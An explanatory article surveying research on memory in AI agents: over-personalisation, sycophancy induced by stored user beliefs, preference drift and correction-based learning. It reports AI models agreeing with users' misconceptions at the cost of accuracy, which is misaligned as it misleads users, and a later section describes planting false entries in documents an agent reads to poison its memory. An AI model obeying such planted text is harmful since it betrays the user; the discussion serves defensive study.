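*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper on its Personal Intelligence feature, uses the term "tunnel vision" for when the model relies too heavily on an inference about the user where it isn't appropriate. For example, someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them, or someone with a marathon coming up asks which socks to buy and sees only running socks. The paper lists wrong inferences separately, such as assuming that concert tickets for a brother's birthday reflect the user's own taste.

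Researchers use the broader term over-personalisation for applying a stored fact or preference where it is irrelevant or harmful. The boundary isn't always clear. A marathon runner may well want running socks, and a coffee lover might enjoy one good café in each city.

A memory from one context can also be useful in another. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Wadsworth Kaplan asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT added a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. A rule that kept health records out of travel planning would have prevented that suggestion.

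The user may not notice that a memory has affected the answer. The programmer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his neighbourhood to see if it could work out the location, then realised that its memory of earlier chats already showed that he lived in Half Moon Bay.

### How an irrelevant memory reaches the answer

Suppose an agent has stored "weekday cooking takes 40 minutes" and the user asks it to book a dentist's appointment. Even if none of its entries concerns dentists, retrieval will typically return the closest few matches, which may include the one about cooking.

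In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems with questions on topics the user had never discussed. The systems still returned many entries, most with low similarity to the question. Hu and colleagues think the systems do this to avoid missing anything useful.

Some products appear to skip the search. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of memories into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. The model then receives every memory in that set along with the dentist request.

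Next, the model gives the retrieved text too much weight. Language models use attention to set how much each piece of text contributes to the next word. After adjusting for length, Hu and colleagues found that models gave memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. High attention doesn't prove that a memory changed the answer, but the models also answered differently when the researchers removed the memories.

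Finally, the model has no instruction to ignore the retrieved text. Prompts usually present memories as facts about the user that should help, and some instruct the model to apply them, as Gao and colleagues' did. The user can't intervene without knowing which entries the agent has retrieved.

Stricter retrieval would not catch every case. Hu and colleagues also wrote "baiting" questions, which are close to the user's interests but not about the user. For example, a keen cook might ask how restaurants schedule their kitchen staff. The memories that one system, MemU, retrieved for such questions had an average similarity of about 80%.

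Pulipaka and colleagues found that an agent is more likely to misapply a memory when it has some link to the question. When they shuffled the memories between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. In the most common pattern, a broad theme connected two unrelated subjects. Stress could have been such a theme for Del Rosario, since both a divorce and a bad day at work cause it.

### How often it happens

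Hu and colleagues built OP-Bench from long conversations between pairs of people, treating one speaker in each pair as the user. It has 1,700 questions about 20 users and tests for three faults:

- irrelevance, such as bringing a user's love of cooking into an answer about web security;
- repetition, or giving much the same answer to different questions;
- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

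They tested six language models without memory and with four memory systems. Memory lowered the average score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o-mini, where higher is better, and its accuracy on LoCoMo, a separate test of recall from the same conversations.

| Memory | Avoiding irrelevance | Avoiding repetition | Avoiding sycophancy | Average | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
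| None | 99.8 | 71.9 | 77.6 | 83.1 | – |
| Plain retrieval of past text | 68.3 | 63.3 | 36.3 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 47.2 | 56.0 | 39.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemOS | 39.7 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 37.7 | 54.0 | 35.9 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

Comparing memory systems with a model that has no memory is harsh on them, since a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly mention their hobbies. The differences between memory systems are more informative. Plain retrieval did the least harm, and the systems that summarise the user or build a profile did more. Better recall doesn't seem to explain the extra harm, because Mem0 recalled almost nothing (6.1%) and still scored well below plain retrieval. That recall figure is so low, though, that something may have gone wrong in the set-up.

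The repetition score is debatable because it measures how similar a model's answers are to one another, and a user would want some similarity. A vegetarian who asks for ten recipes should get ten without meat.

PersistBench tests how well models handle memories already in the prompt. It has 200 questions on leakage, where a memory from one area of life intrudes on another, and 200 on sycophancy. A further 100 questions call for a memory, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring everything it knows about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models, and these are some of the failure rates:

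| Model | Leakage (%) | Sycophancy (%) | Failure to use a helpful memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

These rates do not measure failures in ordinary use, because a search program generated the questions by looking for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. The researchers then kept the questions that also made other models fail. They also asked each leakage and sycophancy question three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was bad. If answers failed independently, a failure rate of 22% per answer would produce the 53%. The same questions probably tend to fail repeatedly, so the true rate per answer is likely between 22% and 53%.

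Models still differ widely. GPT-4o leaked little, but it also missed more than half of the helpful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and missed almost none, so a model can use its memories without often applying them where they don't belong. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Both benchmarks test conversation. Neither shows how often an agent with access to a calendar would add ten minutes to the dentist's appointment.

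### When a remembered belief becomes evidence

Suppose the user once told the agent that rinsing raw chicken makes it safer to eat. The agent can store this as an accurate record of what the user believes, but it should not use the entry as evidence that rinsing works.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make this mistake. Their benchmark, MIST, draws on 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which people had largely agreed. For each, they generated a conversation in which a user expresses a misconception to an assistant. They then asked the model the question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with what a memory system had extracted from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that switched to the answer the misconception favoured.

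GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was 5.7% with the full conversation, 18.1% with memories from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On the science questions, it was 1.1% with the full conversation and no more than 3.7% with any memory system. The other four models showed the same pattern on the dilemmas. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

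Extraction probably contributes to sycophancy by separating the user's claim from the assistant's reply. When the assistant in the conversation challenged the user's misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0, which extracts mainly what the user said, it hardly changed (43.7% and 42.1%). Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% only when the user also admitted the mistake, which put the correction in the user's own words.

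Bensal and colleagues call extraction the main cause, but on the moral dilemmas, how the prompt presents the text seems to matter about as much. Sycophancy was about 6% when the model read the whole conversation as an ordinary chat. It rose to 21.4% when the same conversation appeared under a heading for memories, and to 20.0% when the extracted memories appeared as chat. It reached 31.2% when the extracted memories appeared under the memory heading. The heading alone may lead a model to treat the text as settled fact.

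In MIST, the agent should always judge the question on its merits. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies what the agent should do with the memory. For example, a preference for concise writing should not make the agent omit required details from a team report, and a favourite laptop should not outrank one with better specifications when the user asks which is better. The table shows the share of correct answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with seven memory systems. The baseline is the same model with the full conversation or, for questions of fact, with no memory.

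| What the agent should do with the memory | Comparison (%) | Seven memory systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it on a question of fact | 74.3 | 56.3–63.4 |
| Limit it to where it applies | 79.0 | 28.0–83.0 |
| Put verified evidence ahead of it | 59.7 | 0.7–84.3 |
| Follow an updated preference | 77.7 | 51.4–78.3 |
| Use it to personalise | 60.3 | 35.0–58.3 |

All seven systems made the model less accurate on factual questions, and none personalised as well as the full conversation did. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, though, they all improved personalisation.

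Some of these errors have causes other than over-personalisation. On the tasks that required limiting a memory, Mem0 with DeepSeek answered 28% correctly and wrongly followed the memory in 21%. The remaining half failed in some other way, probably because Mem0 had not kept details that the task needed.

Still, with Qwen3-8B and three of the systems, 61% to 62% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant information. On the conflict tasks, A-Mem always retrieved both the user's preference and the evidence against it, yet the model answered only 25.9% correctly. LightMem retrieved the preference without the evidence in 89% of cases, and the model got none of those right. Better retrieval would therefore help LightMem on these tasks, but not A-Mem.

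### What users prefer

Benchmarks of this kind depend on the researchers' view of when personalisation is inappropriate, and users may disagree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgements from 87 users, who built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had really asked. The same language model wrote both answers, one with nine retrieved memories and one with none.

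When the answers with memory were generated under an ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred them in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred the answers without memory in 41.9%, and had no preference in the rest. When the instruction was to use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer, the figures were 43.3% with memory and 40.6% without. When it was to personalise whenever possible, they were 34.6% and 49.3%.

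So people can like personalisation, but they like it less when the model pushes it. Preferences also varied by model, which the averages don't show. With the ordinary instruction, participants chose the version with memory more often than the one without for Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the version without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

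For each participant, the researchers selected the 15 questions out of 100 where memory changed the answer most, so these figures don't describe typical use. Participants' preferences were also fairly unstable. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a formula that predicts which answer a person will prefer. A language model wrote a list of criteria from examples of participants' choices, and training set the weight of each one. The two criteria with the most weight were unrelated to memory. They were the number of headings and the length of the answer, and people tended to prefer more of both. Next came the relevance of the memories to the question, and whether the evidence justified the model's personal assumptions about the user, with unwarranted assumptions counting against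 an answer.

On the 291 comparisons where participants had a strong preference, the formula predicted their choice 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. A better baseline, guessing the more popular version for each language model, would have been right about 64% of the time on the paper's figures. The formula therefore captured something about individual answers, but less than the comparison with 55.0% implies.

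Ready-made automatic judges did little better than chance and were biased towards personalisation. Participants chose the memory version in 45.0% of these comparisons, whereas GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it in 67.2% and a published reward model chose it in 81.1%. Training an assistant on such scores would probably make it bring up the user's life more often than the user wanted. The bias may not extend to judges given detailed instructions to look for misuse. Pulipaka and colleagues found that their judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as six human annotators did.

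### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedies either keep memories out of the prompt or tell the model to be careful with them. Both tend to suppress useful memories too.

| Remedy | Tested by | Effect on misuse | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cut-off raised from 0 to 60% | Pulipaka and colleagues | Leakage 50% → 0%; sycophancy 88% → 14% | Failure to use helpful memories 20% → 97% |
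| Separate language model selects the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | Leakage 50% → 31%; sycophancy nearly unchanged | Failure to use helpful memories 19% → 27% |
| Filtering or condensing after retrieval | Hu and colleagues | Score up by as much as 20% | Recall down by as much as 8.5% |
| Instruction to use memory only when appropriate | Xiang and colleagues | Conflict tasks up 31.6 points with the full conversation, 9.8 with A-Mem | Personalisation down 13 to 21 points |
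| Warning that memories may be opinions | Bensal and colleagues | Moral sycophancy 41.0% → 26.5% | Recall 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's replies too | Bensal and colleagues | Moral sycophancy 41.0% → 20.3% | Recall 73.6% → 75.2% |
| Summaries in place of extracted memories | Bensal and colleagues | Moral sycophancy 41.0% → 12.8% | Recall 73.6% → 75.7% |

The similarity cut-off prevents leakage by discarding almost all memories. It can't do much better, because some memories the agent needs don't resemble the request, while the questions meant to bait it closely match memories it should ignore. A language model can judge relevance more accurately. When one selected the memories, the loss was smaller, but the agent still failed nearly a third of the leakage questions.

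The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model uses memories. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several prompts on five models. One told the model to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary, which reduced misuse but suppressed helpful personalisation. An optimisation program that revised the prompt using failed answers produced one with a better balance. This prompt told the model to classify memories as directly relevant, relevant as context or irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as fact.

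Asking the model to check its own answer can make the answer worse. When Xiang and colleagues added "Are you sure?", average performance fell by 9.9 to 27.7 points, and personalisation fell by at least 22 points. They suggest that the question reinforces an answer already shaped by memory. However, the question doesn't mention memory, so the model may instead have abandoned correct answers.

The last two remedies in the table seem to avoid the trade-off, though the recall test measures only whether an agent can retrieve facts, not whether it gives suitably personal answers. Bensal and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback to each. Extracting the assistant's replies often merged the user's misconception and the assistant's correction into one muddled opinion attributed to the user. The summaries have no way of reconciling new information with old, so contradictions would build up over a long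 history. Both remedies work by restoring a correction that extraction had dropped, so they would have done little for Del Rosario, whose divorce the chatbot had recorded correctly.

Users can also set limits themselves. Hindustan Times reports that Google now lets people keep personalisation on while blocking specific information from coming up again. That would have kept the divorce out of Del Rosario's conversations about work. But unless users can limit the block to certain tasks, it would also have kept the divorce out of his travel planning, which was the reason he had mentioned it.

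## When the user's preferences change

An agent can store a preference correctly and still be wrong about it a year later because what the user wants has changed. This change is called preference drift, and a preference that the agent keeps after it is stale. Habits can change too. For example, a user who starts choosing quicker recipes no longer needs 42 minutes to cook, even if they feel the same about cooking.

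Habits and preferences can also change separately. For example, a user who had a regular call after dinner may stop minding late food once the calls end. The right buffer would then be smaller, but an agent couldn't detect this from the cooking times.

### One early dinner

Suppose the agent has been reserving 42 minutes because of the six late dinners, and the seventh is ready after 34. There are at least three possible explanations:

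- Lasting change: the user has moved to quicker recipes, and the agent should shorten the slot.
- Temporary exception: the user's partner is away this week and the user is cooking for one. The agent should shorten the slot until the partner returns.
- Noise: cooking times vary, and the agent should leave the slot alone.

The agent would record the same 34 minutes in each case. If overruns vary as much as the earlier calculation assumed, about one dinner in 24 would be this quick by chance, or roughly one every five weeks.

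The agent can rule out noise fairly soon by observing later dinners. It takes longer to tell a temporary change from a permanent one, because a week of cooking for one looks just like the first week of a permanent change.

### Stability against speed

Suppose the change lasts, and the agent can see how long cooking takes. The six dinners overran by 10 minutes on average, and every later dinner takes exactly 30 minutes. For simplicity, assume the length of the slot doesn't affect how long the user takes.

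After n punctual dinners, the plain average is 60/(6 + n) minutes. It falls below one minute only after 55 punctual dinners, or 11 weeks of weekday cooking. The Bayesian estimate needs 54, because its prior counts for only half a dinner. The agent also takes longer to adjust when its record is longer. If it had started with 60 late dinners, it would need 541 punctual ones, or about two years of weekdays.

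Exponential smoothing avoids this by giving the latest dinner a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.2,

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest overrun.

Each punctual dinner reduces the estimate by a fifth, so after n of them it is 10 × 0.8ⁿ minutes. It falls below one minute after 11 punctual dinners, no matter how many late ones came before.

| Punctual dinners since the change | Plain average (minutes) | Exponential smoothing (minutes) |
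|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 55 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The price of this speed is that the estimate never settles. In a long record, the latest dinner has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The variance of the estimate is the variance of a single dinner multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

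0.2² + 0.16² + 0.128² + … = 0.04 / (1 − 0.64) = 1/9.

If single dinners have a variance of 12, the smoothed estimate would typically be off by about 1.2 minutes. A plain average is equally accurate after nine dinners, and it keeps improving with more dinners as long as the habit stays the same. After 60 dinners, the average would typically be off by 0.4 minutes, while the smoothed estimate would still be off by 1.2.

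A designer can choose a different weight, but a faster response always means more noise.

| Weight of the latest dinner | Punctual dinners needed to fall below one minute | Error variance as a share of one dinner's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 1/19 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1/3 |

The best weight depends on how often the user's habits change, and a new user's record can't show that.

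### Looking for the moment of change

With change detection, the agent keeps using the plain average as long as new dinners fit it. When they stop fitting, it sets the old records aside and starts a new average.

The agent can test the fit with the same comparison as for the dinner cooked alone. A punctual dinner is exp(100/24), or about 64.5, times as likely if the typical overrun is now 0 minutes as if it is still 10. For the dinner that took 34 minutes, the ratio is only 2.3.

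The agent also needs an assumption about how often habits change. Suppose it assumes a 1 in 100 chance of a change before each dinner. One punctual dinner then raises the probability that the habit has changed to 39%, and a second raises it to 98%. The agent would respond after two dinners instead of 11, and between changes it would be as accurate as the plain average.

The change in this example is easy to detect because it is large, sudden and of a size the agent was already looking for. If the typical overrun fell from 10 minutes to 7, a 7-minute overrun would be only about 1.5 times as likely under the new habit as under the old one. A habit that changes over several months has no single moment of change to detect. The new estimate is also uncertain at first, because it is based on two dinners.

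Change detection also doesn't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary exception. Two quick dinners while the partner is away would make the agent discard its estimate and start again, and it would have to relearn the late dinners when the partner returned. It would do better to keep the old estimate in case the routine resumes.

### Why written memories go stale differently

A numerical estimate of cooking time shifts slightly after every dinner, but a stored sentence such as "weekday dinners take about 40 minutes" stays the same until some process rewrites it, however many quick dinners follow. If the agent also stores a newer entry that says 30 minutes, both entries match a question about cooking equally well, and a similarity search can't identify the current one because it ignores dates.

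Users also rarely announce a change. People don't usually tell their calendar that they have started to cook faster.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the two benchmarks on which Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem. Its simulated users' histories average about four years, with roughly 48 preference changes each. About 36 of these are new preferences, 7.5 are old ones that lapse, and 5 are changes to existing ones. About a fifth of the recorded behaviour is noise, such as an order placed for someone else.

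The researchers compared two kinds of memory. The first was a single summary of the user's preferences, which the language model rewrote whenever new records arrived. Its instructions were to replace old preferences that the new records contradicted. The second stored the records in pieces and retrieved up to eight pieces that resembled the request.

Most models had a higher average score with the summary than with retrieval. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.4% with the summary and 43.0% with retrieval, and GPT-5 scored 42.1% and 41.0%. Exceptions included GLM-4.5 in its reasoning mode, which scored 31.1% with the summary and 33.6% with retrieval. However, the summary made most models less consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 25.9% of tasks in all four attempts with the summary and 29.9% with retrieval, perhaps because the summary can come out differently each time it is rewritten.

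These scores cover every task, including those where the relevant preference had never changed. Chen and colleagues examine drift in a case study of one simulated user, a 26-year-old official who gave up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes and later stopped eating pork. The summary recorded both changes. When she asked for a dessert, retrieval ranked a spicy Sichuan order from four years earlier as the closest match. After she gave up pork, it returned old orders for pork trotter hotpot without the update that she no longer ate pork. Over her 20 tasks, the summary scored 18 points higher than retrieval.

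The researchers attribute most of her 18-point gap to stored preferences that retrieval failed to return. Some of those preferences had not changed, including her rule of ordering only from shops rated 4.3 or higher. They chose her tasks to show the two memories diverging, so her case illustrates how retrieval can fail but not how often.

### Changes that nobody announces

Some users in VitaBench 2.0 say that they have changed their minds. One tells the assistant to favour watermelon from then on when ordering fruit tea. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) covers changes that the user never states. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. The users mention life events, such as a promotion, that changed some of their preferences, but they don't say what they now want.

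In one history, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia likes to be encouraged with stories. After several upheavals, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the model has to choose among five replies, one of which tells her a story.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of 4,245 such questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Their low scores are less surprising given that the set included only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, which excluded any that a model could solve from the options alone.

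All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was small (25.1% against 27.9%). When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly. Most of this excess came from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. For histories written by the other two language models, it was 25.7% and 24.6%. So the 25 models did have trouble with change, but most of their errors had other causes.

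In a smaller test that better isolates the difficulty, Li and colleagues tested two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions with different versions of the history.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | Gemini 4 Argon (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
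| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Removing irrelevant conversations didn't help, but stating the change did, so the models had trouble working out what the event implied. They did worse with their own notes than with the conversations, although the researchers had told them to record any changed preference. A rewritten summary may therefore work well when users state their changes, as some do in VitaBench 2.0, but may lose the evidence when they don't.

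Keyword search was even worse at finding that evidence. It returned the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, whereas picking messages at random would have returned it for 22.1%. Someone describing a promotion seldom uses the words that later appear in a question about encouragement. Favouring recent messages didn't help either. With only the ten latest messages, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8%.

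People can often guess the intended change. When three annotators knew the old preference and read what the user had said about the event, the majority chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. This shows only that people agree on how such an event would typically affect someone, and a particular restaurant owner might still want stories.

Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of the events that took place, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An agent that assumed several large changes after every new experience would therefore usually be wrong.

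Even the 17.5% includes some noise, because people may rate the same preference differently two weeks later for no particular reason. The plans that participants cancelled could have shown how much noise there was, but the estimate excludes them. The participants were also unusual. Nearly all were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

### Learning from corrections

A user who notices the agent's mistake can correct it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) models this as a series of T tasks during which the user's preferences change at most K times. An agent that updates its memory at the first error after each change makes at most K errors because of these changes. If it never learns from its errors, the expected number grows in proportion to T. Over 250 dinners with one change halfway through, an agent that updates could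 choose one wrong slot, and one that never learns could choose about 125.

In the model, asking questions in advance doesn't prevent these errors, because the agent asks only when it is unsure, and a stale entry doesn't make it unsure. The agent could be designed to ask occasionally whether an old entry still holds, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof also assumes that the agent learns from a correction exactly what the user now wants.

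Their method, PAHF, has a three-step loop:

1. Before acting, the agent looks in its memory, and asks the user if the request is ambiguous and it finds nothing relevant.
2. It acts on the request, the retrieved preferences and any answer.
3. If the user corrects the result, it rewrites the closest existing note, or adds a new one if none is close enough.

In the paper's example, the agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when it brings her a Coke, she tells it that she prefers tea when sleepy. A day later it brings tea, and she tells it that she now wants coffee. The first correction adds a condition to the Coke entry, and the second replaces the tea entry. The agent can tell which change to make from her wording, but it would not have had enough information if she had only left the drink untouched.

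The researchers tested this in four phases, with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. The agent learned each user's preferences in the first phase and used them without feedback in the second. In the third, the users had new preferences and the agent met the same situations again, with feedback. The fourth tested what the agent had learned about the new preferences, again without feedback.

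| Agent | Robot, before the change (%) | Robot, after (%) | Shopping, before (%) | Shopping, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot test, the agent that learned only by asking questions did worse after the user's preferences changed than an agent with no memory. It had largely stopped asking because its outdated notes already seemed to contain the answers. The two agents that learned from corrections recovered almost completely.

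The shopping results are harder to interpret because all three agents with memory, including the one that only asked questions, did far better after the preferences changed than before. The new preferences may have been easier to learn, or the agents may have benefited from the extra practice.

In both tests, the simulated users corrected the agent's mistakes and explained what was wrong. A real user whose dinner is ready early might just start eating, and the agent would then depend on noticing the time.

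### A change of mind or a false entry

Learning quickly from corrections also makes an agent easier to mislead. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has learned that its user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, it reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity only in quick team meetings. The remark may have been sarcasm after a long answer, or an outsider trying to change the agent's behaviour may have put it in a document that the agent read.

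All four can produce the same sentence, so the agent can't tell them apart by wording alone. The sentence's source helps, but users paste text from other people's documents into their own messages, and they also announce real changes in documents that the agent reads later. Timing is unreliable too, since an outsider may be able to choose when the agent sees the text.

The researchers prove that these clues have a limit. If an agent considers only the source and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference, the share of false entries it accepts plus the share of genuine changes it rejects can't fall below a minimum. That minimum depends on how closely false entries resemble genuine changes. In a matched test, they estimated it at about 66%. A rule that trusted only the user's own messages came close to this minimum, with a total of 67%: it accepted 21% of the false entries and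 rejected 46% of the genuine changes.

The CAPTURE system takes the history of the user's preferences into account. When new evidence arrives, it can keep the old entry, add a new one, revise an entry, limit it to certain situations, quarantine the new claim or ask the user.

It also sorts entries by how long they are likely to last. Without fresh confirmation, and before a learned adjustment, confidence halves in about 69 days for a lasting preference, a week for a preference tied to a project or setting, and a day and a half for a passing goal. The system overwrites a lasting preference only after at least two high-confidence pieces of evidence from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session.

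A claim in quarantine can't affect the agent's answers, and the system drops it after 14 days unless further evidence supports it. For the cooking slot, "weekday dinners now take 30 minutes" could stay in quarantine until a few more dinners confirmed it. But if the user cooks a roast only once a month, the system would drop a claim about any change in that routine before the agent could see a second example.

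Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 generated conversations with 96 simulated users.

| How the memory handles updates | Genuine changes followed (%) | Planted entries that affected answers (%) | Sarcasm, typos and weak evidence accepted as changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent entries | 85.7 | 51.6 | 41.2 |
| Replaces whatever a new claim contradicts | 81.5 | 34.8 | 24.1 |
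| Trusts only the user's own messages | 74.1 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Simpler model trained on the same labels | 82.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5 | 11.5 | 8.9 |

CAPTURE followed nearly as many genuine changes as the memory that favoured recent entries, and accepted far fewer false changes. The simpler model did almost as well, so much of the benefit came from training on labelled examples. Removing the separate timescales lowered the share of genuine changes that CAPTURE followed by 5.4 points, and removing the option to ask lowered it by 3.6 points.

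CAPTURE lost its security advantage when the attacker could study the system and tailor the wording of planted entries to it. Those entries then succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% of the time against the rule that trusted only the user's messages, a difference that could be due to chance. CAPTURE still followed genuine changes in the user's preferences better than the rule did.

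The researchers also ran it on HorizonBench, which has no planted entries. There, it revised beliefs correctly 78% of the time, compared with 79% for the memory that favoured recent entries. Both figures are well above the 52.8% that Li and colleagues report for the best of their 25 models, so the two papers probably measure different things.

Hossain and colleagues asked 40 people to use an assistant for four to six sessions each over two to three weeks. The assistant had no memory, so none of the systems under test could influence what people said to it. After each session, participants reviewed the preferences the researchers' software had extracted and labelled each one genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each system, with six planted entries added per person.

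A judge preferred CAPTURE's answers to those of an assistant without personalisation in 67.5% of comparisons. The system that replaced contradicted entries was preferred to the same assistant in 63.0%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The difference was clearer for planted entries, of which 12% succeeded against CAPTURE and 28% against the other system. Participants rated CAPTURE's answers 4.1 out of 5 on average and the other system's 3.8.

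In the replay, CAPTURE received the participant's stored label whenever it asked a question, so it never had to deal with a user who ignored or misunderstood the question, as it would in real use. The labels are also uncertain, because a participant who called a preference genuine at the end of a session was predicting that it would last, and a study of two to three weeks is too short to show whether it did.

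## How an agent's adjustments alter the evidence it learns from

A promotion or a new diet can change a user's preferences, but so can the agent. Each adjustment it makes affects what the user does next, and so what the agent records and learns from, which creates a feedback loop. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a design for agents with memory and presents its loop as steady progress in which "each interaction improves understanding", but in the late-dinner example the loop could just as well preserve a mistake.

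### How a buffer hides its own evidence

Suppose the agent notices a dinner only when it runs late, because that is when the user moves the next calendar entry. The agent now reserves 42 minutes. The user moves nothing if cooking still takes 40 minutes, or if they have switched to quick recipes and cook in 30. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it never gets evidence for removing the buffer. A 45-minute dinner does leave a record, which suggests a longer slot, so the buffer can grow but not shrink.

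An agent that also counted the dinners that were not late could learn from a run with no late ones. It chose the buffer so that one dinner in four would still overrun. If that rate were right, the chance of 20 dinners in a row without a late one would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. With a buffer that only one dinner in ten exceeds, the chance would be 12%, so a more cautious agent learns less from the same run.

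Medical predictions can have the same problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it, and that acting on predictions can make a model less accurate. If treatment keeps high-risk patients healthy, a model retrained on their records could wrongly rate them as low-risk.

An agent that offers help less often gets fewer reactions to learn from. Shao and colleagues note that this could happen to Coco, their desktop assistant, if it learned only from its user's reactions to its offers, since those reactions could teach it to make fewer. They therefore have a model look back through the user's activity for signs that the user needed help that Coco didn't offer, such as repeating the same operation or getting stuck.

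In the dinner example, the simplest remedy is to record how long cooking takes each time, whether or not it runs late. *Affective Agent* (2026), a design for wearable devices, keeps a similar record of each recent intervention, with its context, time and measured effectiveness. To do this, a calendar agent would need a sensor in the kitchen or a user willing to report when the food is ready.

The agent could instead drop the buffer on an occasional evening to test whether the user still needs it. With the earlier penalties of three units for a late minute and one for a spare minute, if dinner still takes 40 minutes, the evening's penalty is about 30 units without the buffer and about 4 with it. If the user now cooks in 30 minutes, keeping the buffer adds about 12 units every evening. Assuming that one dinner is enough to show whether the cooking time has changed, a test would reduce the expected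 total penalty over the next 60 dinners if there were more than about a 3.5% chance that the buffer was out of date.

This test inconveniences the user and anyone waiting for the food or for a call afterwards. The agent could run it on evenings with nothing planned after dinner, but the user might cook more slowly then, which would make the result less useful.

### A buffer that the cook fills

So far, the length of the slot has not affected how long the user takes to cook. Now suppose the user slows down to use half of any extra time. With no buffer, dinner overruns the original 30 minutes by 10, and each minute of buffer adds half a minute to that overrun. The agent sets each new buffer equal to the latest overrun, and cooking times don't otherwise vary.

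| Dinner | Buffer (minutes) | Overrun past 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 19.4 |

The buffer stops changing when it equals the overrun it produces:

buffer = 10 + 0.5 × buffer, so buffer = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20.

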